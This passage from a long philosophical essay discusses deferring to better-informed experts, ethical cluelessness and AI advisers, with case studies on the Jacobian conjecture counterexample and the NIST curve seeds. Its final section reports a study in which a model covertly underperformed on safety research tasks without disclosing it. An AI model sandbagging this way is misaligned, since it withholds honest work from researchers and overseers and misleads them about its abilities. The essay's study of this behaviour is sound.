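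The promise is realistic when two parties sign an enforceable contract, because neither can change it without the other's consent. It is less realistic in politics. In *Eliciting Awareness*, a politician drafting environmental law consults a scientist, who knows that melting permafrost can release methane and cause further warming. If she favours strict rules everywhere, she may not tell him this, because he might then write different rules for different circumstances and make some of them less strict. Piermont doubts that a politician could credibly promise to let an adviser decide which draft becomes law, and he reads his theorem as an impossibility result for such cases.

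A second theorem shows that the client can be certain of the outcome he intends only if the expert strictly gains whenever a further disclosure changes the contract. The obvious remedy, paying the broker the same fee whatever the investor buys, therefore doesn't guarantee that outcome, because she would be indifferent and have no reason either to hide exchange rates from him or to mention them.

The client must also decide whether to propose the contract that is best for him now or start with one the expert dislikes, so that he can offer her less later. In the first example, suppose he opens with α instead of β. If the broker then tells him about exchange rates, he can choose α and β and get 5, because she prefers her payoff of 1 to the 0 she gets from α. But if she has nothing to reveal, he is left with α and gets 2, when he could have had 3.

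| Opening contract | If the broker can reveal exchange rates | If she has nothing to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| β | 4 | 3 |
| α | 5 | 2 |

Opening with α is better on average if he thinks there is more than an even chance that she has this to reveal. Piermont's third theorem is about a cautious client, who can't put a probability on what the expert might reveal and wants the best guaranteed result. In every round, such a client should propose the contract that would be best for him if she had nothing more to reveal, among those she would accept. His payoff can then never fall, because he can always propose the same contract again. The worst case is that she has nothing to add, and his contract is already the best one for that case.

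This rule is easy to follow because the client doesn't have to think about what he is missing. Its quality depends on whether he has no idea of the probabilities. A client with a long record of what brokers have told people like him might reasonably take the gamble on α, though he would need to know both how often they disclosed something and how valuable it was.

Piermont also asks whether an outsider with unlimited power to enforce rules could do better for the client. He requires that, whatever the two parties are aware of, the rules lead both to reveal everything, leave no way to help one without hurting the other, and leave the client no worse off than if he had acted alone. No such rules give the client more than the cautious procedure does, provided he settles ties in the expert's favour. Opening with α fails the last requirement, because if the broker has nothing to reveal, the investor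 ends up worse off than he would have been alone.

### When the client also has something to reveal

All of this assumes that the expert is aware of everything the client is aware of. Often the expert isn't, as when the patient has thought of the dust in her workshop and her doctor has not. Piermont gives an example of such a case in which no rule can both get the two sides to reveal what they are aware of and use it efficiently.

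Suppose both parties know of a plan that is worth nothing to either of them. The client alone knows of a second plan, worth 1 to him and 2 to the expert. The expert alone knows of a third, worth 2 to the client and 1 to her. If both speak, an efficient rule has to choose the second plan or the third:

- If it chooses the second, the client gets 1. He would have done better to say nothing, because the rule would then have chosen the expert's plan and he would have got 2.
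- If it chooses the third, the expert gets 1. She would have got 2 by saying nothing.

Each of them would like only the other to speak. In the earlier examples, the investor could reward the broker for each disclosure by moving to a contract better for her. Here, any choice that rewards one of them for speaking gives the other a reason to stay silent.

The example doesn't allow the parties to pay each other. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, study a setting with payments. They combine negotiation, in which participants use their expertise to work out what there is to gain, with a more traditional mechanism that divides the gains. In one of their examples, the development of stealth aircraft, the military had to find out which designs were possible as well as what each would cost. Piermont notes that his results broadly agree with theirs, in that both procedures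 let people reveal their awareness in stages and require the designer to keep commitments along the way. He also mentions a 2020 paper by Herweg and Schmidt, in which competition leads sellers to point out design flaws that a buyer hasn't thought of.

The patient's case is easier than Piermont's example because she and her doctor both want her to get better, so she loses nothing by telling him about the dust. The difficulty arises when the parties want different things, as when two companies plan a joint product and each knows of a design that would suit the other better.

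### What if a disclosure changes the value of the old contract?

Piermont assumes that learning about a new contract never changes what the client thinks of the contracts he already knew. The investor who has never thought about exchange rates values α at 2, β at 3 and γ at 1, and his values stay the same after the broker tells him about exchange rates. This makes sense if he has seen how the assets performed over many years, since his averages would already include the effect of exchange rates. But someone who has never thought of a risk may instead have valued his options as if it didn't exist. Piermont acknowledges that the assumption rules out cases where an entirely new idea overturns what the client already understands.

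Lei and Zhao's model shows that the assumption can easily fail. An investor who has thought only of state 0.5 considers the investment at 0.6 perfect. Once she hears of the other states, she realises that investment will usually be too defensive or not defensive enough. The surprise party example raised the same problem for credences, because a new possibility changed the relative likelihood of two old ones.

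Suppose the investor commits to β because he values it at 3, and the broker then tells him that a foreign government may seize it, which lowers its value to him to −1. The other payoffs are as before, and he still can't make a contract depend on the exchange rate. If he were free to choose, he would switch to α and get 2. But the broker would get nothing from α, and she can insist on β, which gives her 2. So the best he can propose is γ, which is worth 1 to him and 4 to her.

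| | Contract | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker says nothing | β | −1, though he expects 3 | 2 |
| She speaks, and he is free to choose | α | 2 | 0 |
| She speaks, and he has committed to β | γ | 1 | 4 |

The commitment still helps him. If he had been free to switch to α, she would never have told him about the risk, and he would have ended up with −1. But the argument for the cautious rule no longer holds, because it relied on his payoff never falling from one round to the next, and his estimate of it has just fallen from 3 to 1. If he had known this could happen, he might not have wanted to choose β merely because it looked best at the time.

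The broker's honesty also becomes more important. If she invented the risk of seizure and he believed her, he would still move to γ, and she would gain 2 by making him give up an asset that was really worth 3 to him. In Piermont's model she can't do this, because nothing she reveals affects how he values β. An investor worried about this could ask for a clause letting him leave the contract if a disclosure makes it look much worse. He would have to limit the clause to risks that someone independent can confirm, and even then it would give the broker a reason to keep quiet about real ones.

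## Does deference help when most of what matters is unforeseen?

Even an expert who hides nothing can reveal only what she is aware of. This is usually enough for the patient with the cough, because she only wants to get better, and lung specialists have thought of most things that could stop her recovering. But impartial altruists try to do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, including people in the distant future, and nobody can foresee more than a few of those consequences.

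Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such a person cannot justify preferring any action to any other on these grounds. He first made the argument in 2025, in posts on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He restates it with three premises in *Cluelessness* (2026). He writes that someone "c-prefers" action A to action B if she prefers A because of an impartial comparison of the two actions' possible consequences.

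- The normative premise: to justify c-preferring A, she must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting her idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with it.
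- The empirical premise: because of unawareness, if nothing else, her understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

If all three are true, she is never justified in c-preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni calls this condition cluelessness. She may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

Her understanding can be coarse because she has never thought of an outcome, or because she is aware of it only as part of a broad category. For example, "Humans settle other planets" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so she can't say how good it would be without refining it much further than anyone can.

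### Expected value without a full list of outcomes

The standard formula for expected value needs a complete list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces it with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value, which an altruist would work out in four steps:

1. She lists the broad hypotheses she is aware of, and adds a catch-all for everything else.
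2. She divides each hypothesis into more specific scenarios.
3. She gives each scenario a value. Since she can't justify a single set of probabilities for the scenarios, she uses every probability distribution that seems reasonable.
4. She calculates the action's expected value under each distribution and keeps all the results.

One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. If A does better under some distributions and B under others, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to A would make it the better choice, but when they are incomparable, a small improvement usually leaves them so.

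His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. The research might change who ends up in lasting control of civilisation. These are two of his estimates, which differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be:

| Who ends up in control | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
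|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The last row is the sum of each change multiplied by its value. The research does good overall on the first estimate and harm on the second. DiGiovanni admits he made the numbers up and says this is the point, because nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges.

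DiGiovanni argues that we can't keep assuming the unforeseen consequences cancel out once we discover a new consideration. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realises that she might be helping dangerous ones win public sympathy. She now has some reason to be more pessimistic about whatever else she has missed, but she can't say how much more. The considerations she thinks of also depend on her interests, her reading and the people she talks to, so they may not be a fair sample.

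The empirical premise also rests on past cases in which a new consideration made a good action look bad. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum in July 2026, DiGiovanni gave the example of the campaign to get people to eat less beef. People who give up beef may eat more chicken and fish instead, and it takes many more of these animals to provide the same amount of meat. The questioner replied that he had seen this point in a post from 2007, and that effective altruists now seemed to be refining old considerations more than finding new ones. DiGiovanni answered that people often know roughly what a risk is but give it too little weight because they haven't thought through how it would come about. That may be true, but it makes such cases weaker evidence that wholly unknown considerations remain.

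### Can someone else's verdict fill the gap?

The normative premise is about the verdict of someone better informed, which suggests that the altruist could find such a person and defer to her. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an essay signed jc and published during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17 to 23 August 2026), makes this reply. The forum lists it as "Two kinds of deference and the normative premise".

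The first kind is structural deference, which concerns only the form of a preference ranking. Suppose an altruist has no preference between funding a vaccine and funding a flood barrier. An extra dollar for the vaccine makes that option slightly better, but she still doesn't prefer it to the barrier. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare argued that people with preferences like these choose badly in some situations, and Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears have since shown that such preferences conflict with other attractive principles. DiGiovanni answers that she can't tell from any of this whether the vaccine or the barrier has better consequences, and jc agrees with him on this point.

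Evidential deference relies on what a better-informed person concludes about the consequences themselves. Suppose a researcher who shares the altruist's impartial standard has studied evidence that the altruist can't inspect, and reports that A has better expected consequences than B. Suppose also that the altruist has independent grounds for thinking the researcher is better informed about this comparison. The report is then evidence about what the altruist's idealised self would say, just as a doctor's advice is evidence about which treatment will work. To exclude it, DiGiovanni would have to require that the altruist be able to reconstruct the researcher's reasoning, which the normative premise doesn't require.

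This seems right, but DiGiovanni may be able to accept it without revising his premise. When critics propose that altruists rely on simple rules of thumb, he asks why we should believe that a rule tracks what our idealised selves would say. He can ask the same about a researcher. If the altruist has a good answer, she can defer to the researcher under the premise as it stands.

For cases with several advisers, jc proposes that if all those the person deferring has good grounds to treat as better informed c-prefer A, their agreement is evidence for A, and that if they disagree, she gets no guidance. She needn't decide how much weight each one deserves. The condition resembles DiGiovanni's rule for comparing actions, with advisers in place of probability distributions. But advisers from one community, like doctors who learned from the same textbook, may all have missed the same considerations.

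### Learning first and choosing later

An altruist may have no such adviser now, but she might become better informed herself. She can't predict what she will think of, so it is hard to see how she could know what her later self would prefer. The essay's most interesting argument is that for one kind of choice she doesn't need to know. Compare two policies:

- Policy P: learn more, then choose from a set of options that includes A.
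- Policy Q: commit to A now.

Under P, she will choose whatever she then ranks highest, and A will still be available. All her possible later selves will therefore agree that their own choice is at least as good as A, whatever they have become aware of, and some will think it better.

Two restrictions apply. Learning must not remove options, as it would if A were a donation that had to arrive this week. Its own consequences must also not be large enough to dominate the comparison.

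The argument assumes that each later self will have a highest-ranked option, but she may not if she is still partly clueless. DiGiovanni described a case of this kind a year earlier. Suppose an altruist would by default take action A, which has an expected value of 10 under one of her distributions and −5 under another. If she thinks harder first, she will find a cautious action worth 1 under both and take that instead. The cautious action is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, but incomparable with A. DiGiovanni concludes that she has no reason to think harder, even if thinking has no side effects and leaves her values unchanged. By the same reasoning, her later self would not consider the cautious action at least as good as A.

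She can avoid this by changing the policy slightly, so that she keeps A as her fallback and gives it up only for something her later self finds definitely better. Work on deference for people with imprecise credences supports this change.

### Deferring to a later self with imprecise credences

Someone has imprecise credences if a set of probability functions represents her beliefs, as in DiGiovanni's model. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, does not hold for such people. Molinari (2023) explains why in *Trust the Evidence*, using an example from the philosopher Roger White.

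Jack has a fair coin, and he knows whether some claim, C, is true. You have no idea, so your credence in C covers the whole range between 0 and 1. He paints over both sides of the coin, then writes whichever is true, "C" or "not C", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. You can bet on the next toss, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $90 if it lands tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = $5 to you.

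Suppose you can look at the coin after it lands and then decide whether to bet. If you see "C", the coin has landed heads only if C is true, so your credence in heads then also ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see "not C". The bet could then be worth anything between −$90 and $100, so accepting and refusing are both permissible. Looking may therefore lead you to turn down a bet that you now value at $5, and on a common decision rule for imprecise credences you may pay a small sum not to look.

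The example also causes trouble for simple rules of deference. You know in advance that your later credence in heads will cover the whole range, so a rule that told you to adopt that range now would make you give up your credence of 0.5 in a fair coin. Molinari proposes two principles that avoid this. They concern the gambles an expert would accept, meaning those with a positive expected value under every probability function in her set:

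- Strong Total Trust: given that the expert would accept a gamble, you would accept it too.
- Weak Total Trust: given that the expert would accept a gamble, you would not accept the opposite side of it.

He proves that people with imprecise credences satisfy the strong principle, and so also the weak one, with respect to their own better-informed selves. Each of your probability functions gives a gamble a positive expected value after every answer that would lead you to accept it. On each function, the gamble's expected value given that you will hear one of those answers is an average of these positive values, so it is positive too.

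Molinari also applies Strong Total Trust to choices between two options, A and B. Suppose a box contains B if the expert definitely prefers B, and A otherwise. Strong Total Trust requires you to prefer the box to A whenever it is possible that the expert will definitely prefer B. The box is policy P with A as the fallback. In the coin case, you would keep the bet after looking if you followed this policy, because you would never definitely prefer to refuse it.

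*Deference principles for imprecise credences* (Molinari, 2025) also defends a more demanding rule, Identity Reflection, for people who are certain they will update by conditionalisation. On this rule, given that your later self will have a certain set of probability functions, you should have that set now. Unlike Strong Total Trust, it can't be used with the modest experts whom Dorst and colleagues discuss.

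Like Good's theorem, all these results assume a fixed set of possibilities. An altruist who expects to think of new ones can't list the answers she might get, so she can't average over them. Option A also becomes a different gamble as her awareness grows, because it has outcomes in possibilities she couldn't describe before. jc acknowledges that results for a fixed set prove nothing here, which is why the essay relies on agreement among later selves.

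That agreement doesn't depend on a list of possibilities, but the altruist still needs a step to get from "all my later selves will approve" to "I should prefer P now". In Molinari's setting, the averaging argument provides that step. Here, she has to assume that she should trust a later self who shares her values and is aware of more possibilities. This assumption is reasonable and resembles the one behind Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection, but no theorem about a fixed set of possibilities can establish it.

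### The side effects of learning

Even if we grant her that trust, the second restriction remains. For each probability distribution she considers reasonable, let g be what she expects to gain by choosing later with A as her fallback. Let s be the value of everything else that learning changes, including any delay to A. Then P is better than Q only if

g + s > 0

under every distribution. The deference argument gives her good reason to think that g is never negative. It says nothing about s. If g is 1 under two distributions, and s is 3 under one and −3 under the other, then P comes out ahead by 4 or behind by 2, and the policies are incomparable.

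DiGiovanni denies that leaving decisions to our successors helps, because our influence on what happens in the meantime is too imprecise. If an altruist saves her money for later, other people may copy her and fail to fund something urgent. An impartial altruist has to count all such effects, however trivial they sound, along with whatever they lead to over the very long run. The essay replies that objections to particular ways of waiting don't show that keeping options open gives her no reason at all. That's correct, but one reason in favour isn't enough if she can't tell how it weighs against the others.

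In the *Cluelessness Critiques Week* discussion thread, a commenter asked why learning should be so much less reliable for altruists than for everyone else, since it works in much the same way whatever a person values. The difference is that altruists have to count more of its effects. If the patient reads a book about lungs, her reading it may also affect strangers centuries from now, but she can ignore that when deciding whether the book will help her get well.

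When asked in the thread whether he had ever taken an action that he should have c-preferred to another, DiGiovanni said he thought not, because on a cosmic scale the unintended effects are far larger than the intended ones. He granted that he would probably not be clueless in an imaginary case where someone is trapped in a box, but he could think of no real case like it. The option-value argument works well in the box case because the side effects of learning can't spread.

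jc argues that one such case is enough to refute DiGiovanni's conclusion, because the conclusion covers all actions and fails if even a single class of comparisons is justified. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, likewise uses contrived cases to reject the most radical reading of the conclusion. But DiGiovanni's practical claim is about the choices people actually face, and the box case does not help an altruist decide between a donation and a year of study. The essay concedes that evidential deference "restores little" and leaves the question of which kinds of learning would work to the empirical premise. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the week's entries did not significantly change the minds of the competition's three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni.

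### When no adviser is aware enough

An expert can be much better informed than the altruist and still not be able to help her. Suppose the altruist thinks that A is better than B by 2 on the considerations she knows of, and that considerations she hasn't thought of could change this by up to 50 in either direction. An expert who has thought of many more considerations puts the difference at 4, and thinks that the rest could change it by up to 30. The expert's range is narrower, but it still runs from −26 to 34, so an honest expert will say that she can't compare A and B. An altruist who defers to her should suspend judgment too.

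If the expert says "A is better", the altruist should ask what she means. She may mean only that A is better on everything she has thought of. Taking this as a verdict on all the consequences would be like assuming the technician's figures cover every disease.

It is also hard to see how an adviser could earn trust on this question. DiGiovanni accepts that people can rely on their judgment about everyday matters, where they understand the causes well and have often succeeded in similar situations. Doctors meet both conditions for common illnesses. Nobody has a record of correctly judging the total consequences of an action, because nobody ever observes them. An adviser could have an excellent record of forecasting the next five years, but in *AMA* DiGiovanni doubts that this accuracy would carry over precisely enough to the far future.

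In a reply on 4 August 2026, DiGiovanni wrote that people with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos could plausibly compare some actions, though getting there seems very hard. The deference argument depends on this, since otherwise there might be no one worth deferring to, even in principle. But an altruist today can't tell from the mere possibility of such an adviser whether working towards one does more good than harm. *One counterexample is enough* (van Hoek, 2026) proposes that a clueless altruist should put less effort into predicting the future and more into preserving her ability to correct her predictions. This is sensible advice for most purposes, but on DiGiovanni's standard it has the same problem, because it too has side effects that she can't weigh.

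She can get more from advisers by asking a narrower question. An epidemiologist may be able to tell her which of two charities will prevent more malaria deaths in the next ten years, and may have a track record she can check. The answer gives her an impartial reason to donate only if she may set aside the consequences she is clueless about, which is known as bracketing. DiGiovanni has doubts about bracketing, but he notes that altruists who accept it should arguably prioritize causes with near-term benefits. For those causes, they can judge their advisers much as a patient judges a doctor.

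## How far should people defer to AI systems that think of more than they do?

Many people now take questions like these to AI systems. The patient with the cough might describe her symptoms to a chatbot, which lists a dozen possible causes, including sarcoidosis and several other diseases she has never heard of. An AI system counts here as aware of a possibility if it can raise that possibility and use it to work out an answer. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind.

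### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts. The answer depends partly on what makes a source an epistemic authority, meaning one whose word on a subject deserves special weight. On one view, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, while on another it need only be better placed than the listener to supply reliable knowledge. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which says that an adviser is an authority for you in some field if you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach your goals there, because it knows the field much better than you do.

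Lange thinks some AI systems meet this definition. They already give reliable advice, some make fewer diagnostic errors than people, and they detect patterns that no person could find. People often struggle to follow how these systems reach their answers, but a patient can't follow a specialist's reasoning either. Lange also argues that if AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, we have a reason to reject the view that authorities need beliefs.

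A patient deciding whether to trust an AI system's diagnosis needs to know how often the system is right, and this doesn't depend on whether it believes what it tells her. It is harder to know whether an AI system is "prepared" to help.

### Should its verdict replace your own reasons?

According to AI preemptionism, you should believe what a reliable AI authority tells you instead of what your own reasons suggested. Lange adapts this view from Linda Zagzebski and others, who defend it for human authorities. The main argument for it is about track records. Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of the yes-or-no questions in some field, and you correctly answer 70%. If you overrule it whenever you disagree, you will be right only 70% of the time, so you would do better to copy it.

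The argument is weaker against someone who weighs the two opinions correctly. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that your errors are independent of the system's. When you agree with it, the probability that it is right rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. When you disagree, it falls to about 0.79. You would still accept its answer every time, so you would lose no accuracy, but you would know which answers are less certain. This matters if the system recommends an operation that you would agree to only if the probability that it is right were at least 0.85.

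Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemptionism are even stronger for AI systems than for human authorities:

- An authority may not have considered every reason the user has. Users of a system with an impressive record may assume that it has.
- People can get stuck trusting a bad authority. AI systems can shape what their users see, and they often lack warning signs such as hesitation.
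- The user gives up her own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan it relied on.

Lange therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an AI system's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. The user defers by default, but withholds deference or reconsiders it in any of these cases:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
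2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Read literally, this rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. Unless one of the four cases applies, the user defers and her own opinion makes no difference. In the example above, she would treat the answers she agreed with and the answers she doubted as equally reliable.

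A preemptionist will worry most about the fourth case, because someone who dislikes a verdict can usually think of a reason the system may have missed. Users could check this by recording how often they are right when they overrule the system. Suppose the system is right in 90 out of 100 cases, and a doctor overrules it in ten of the 100. If she is right in seven of those ten, together they get 94 right. If she is right in only three, they get 86, fewer than the system alone, so she should overrule it less.

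Lange thinks the total evidence view also has practical advantages. Experts who must watch for exceptions keep their skills, and the view provides a reason to keep people in control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. It also explains why distrust can be reasonable. Lange concludes that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, although some narrow systems for reading medical images come close. AI systems have become much more capable since 2025, but the conditions also require people to test a system in its field and keep checking it, however capable it is.

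### What changes when the advantage is awareness?

Preemptionism and the total evidence view both concern claims the user already has reasons for or against. The patient has no reasons of her own about sarcoidosis, so she has none to replace or weigh. The two views differ only about the possibilities she already had in mind, such as bronchitis and asthma.

Lange's exceptions also work less well here. A technician who has never heard of sarcoidosis won't disagree with the chatbot about it, so the absence of a conflicting authority is weak evidence that the chatbot is right. Because developers mostly test systems on questions people already know how to ask, a suggestion nobody had thought of is likely to come from the least tested part of a system's work.

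The fourth exception is the hardest to judge. If a system has thought of far more than you have, it has probably thought of your reasons too, but it can still miss something you know. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) gives an example. Cook asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what most mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one, but a mathematician had done so a couple of days earlier, using a Claude model.

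Claude asked whether Cook had a source, and Lange likewise suggests giving a system the reasons it may have missed and asking it to reassess. This usually takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before overruling a system.

### Checking a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture was that some polynomial map then reverses the original one, which implies that *no* two points end up in the same place.

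In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this is false. He had found a counterexample using the model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports. The mathematician Terence Tao gives it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. It is a map from three numbers (z₁, z₂, z₃) to three others, and it sends all three of these points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

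- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

No map can reverse this, because it would have to send one point back to three. Part of the check takes only a few seconds. The formula for the third number is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

For the second point, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required. The other two formulas are longer, and one also has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but this is routine algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

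Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, but a general polynomial of the degree used here has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

Mathematicians had always known that the conjecture might be false, so Claude didn't make them aware of that possibility. They lacked a particular map. They could describe the whole infinite collection of polynomial maps in advance, as a raffle organiser can describe his tickets. So this was partly a gap in awareness and partly a very difficult search.

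They could also accept the counterexample before they understood why it existed. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. Tao gives a geometric explanation that goes further. The map is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why three points can end up in the same place. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction.

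### Finding where the seeds came from

The second case was a historical puzzle. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, and the most widely used curves come from an American standard of 2000. Each curve depends on a number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied these seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

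According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, put a joke such as "Jerry deserves a raise" through a scrambling procedure called a hash function and later forgot the exact words. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for the missing phrases. He quoted an account in which Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, without success.

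There was no phrase. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock.

Earlier searchers came close to considering this. Valsorda listed many variations to try, including different punctuation, different ways of numbering the attempts and repeated hashing, but all of them began with a phrase. He also warned that people's recollections might be wrong. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023), Steve Weis, who had investigated the seeds, said they "could be anything", even the results of rolling dice. But he took their length, 160 bits, as a sign that someone had used the hash function SHA-1, which produces output of exactly that length.

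The searchers had a catch-all for explanations that didn't involve a phrase, but neither Valsorda's announcement nor Weis's remarks mention a generator started from a clock. Cryptographers know what such a generator is, so the omission was closer to Gregory's failure to attend to the silent dog than to the lack of a concept.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees had also looked for the phrase and failed to find it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an employee then gave Claude the problem without mentioning the phrase theory. Claude guessed that the software had used a standard generator from the 1990s and wrote a program to look for signs of one. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero. The odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 5,810, but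 it would be expected from a generator that supplies 31 bits at a time.

Leaving out the phrase theory may have helped, for the same reason that the patient shouldn't tell a second doctor what the first one said. One success can't establish this, since Claude might have found the answer anyway.

Checking the answer was easy. The seed for the most popular curve, P-256, is the 1,842nd 20-byte block that the generator produces when started from the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) verified the procedure by rewriting it in another programming language. A match by coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 8,000 blocks for each second there are only about 2³⁹ candidates, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

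The origin of the seeds does not settle whether the curves are safe. One proposed way of planting a weakness would have required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or 2⁷⁰ options. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds, and he concludes that this rules the method out. But the NSA published only about half of the usable seeds the generator produced, leaving out the 876th block for P-256 among others, and nobody has fully explained why. Anyone with a computer can confirm where the seeds came from, but most people have to rely on cryptographers to judge what this implies about a backdoor.

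AI systems have also found dangers that experts missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, experts had missed it in years of review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, but cryptographers can follow its steps once it is written down.

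### Can people learn to see what the system sees?

Mathematicians needed only one map and cryptographers only one explanation. A doctor would gain more if an AI system could also teach her to notice what it notices. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether this is possible with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and prepared them for teaching in four steps:

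1. They searched for simple patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that correspond to a plan over several moves.
2. They kept the patterns that contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They kept those that they could teach to another AI system, so that it got better at a task.
4. They turned what was left into chess puzzles.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the kingside with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

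Any grandmaster knows that the queen can go to c1, but most of them lack the plan that makes this a good move. Similarly, the tenant knew both clauses of her lease but hadn't put them together. Schut and colleagues found that the new ideas often combine familiar ones in ways that break the usual principles of chess. They suspect that people decide too quickly which ideas are relevant to a position.

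This is encouraging, but only four people took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The third step also removed any idea that another AI system couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not how many they can learn. Someone who isn't a grandmaster would probably learn less from the same examples.

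### When nobody can check the answer

It is much harder to tell whether an AI system has given good advice about which research to pursue than whether a chess program plays well, because the program's games are won or lost. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. This is weak evidence that the model did better than chance, since someone tossing a coin for each pair would do as well about one time in 25, and 60% was the highest score among the models tested.

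Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results give no sign that models' rapid progress in mathematics has carried over to judging proposals, though the test used too few pairs to establish that models are getting worse at it.

A model would also lose a point on this test if it rejected a proposal because of a real flaw that the experts had missed. The score can't distinguish this from poor judgment, because the experts' opinion is the only standard. If the model named the flaw, the experts could look for it and perhaps change their minds, but they can't do this when the model only picks one of two proposals.

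### An adviser that holds back

An AI system may also fail to help when it could. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research on making models more capable.

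Jäger's definition requires an authority to be prepared to help as well as able. A model that finds excellent counterexamples for mathematicians may still withhold ideas from a safety researcher, so a good record on one kind of task is limited evidence that the model will help with another. The researcher could not tell from the model's list that any ideas were missing. Mechanisms that reward disclosure, such as Piermont's, depend on knowing what the expert wants, which may be unclear for an AI system.

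The researcher could describe the same task in two ways and compare the results, or give it to models from different companies. If one model raises a serious problem and another doesn't, she has learned something about both. But the comparison won't reveal a problem that all the models withhold, or one they all overlook because they were trained on similar data.

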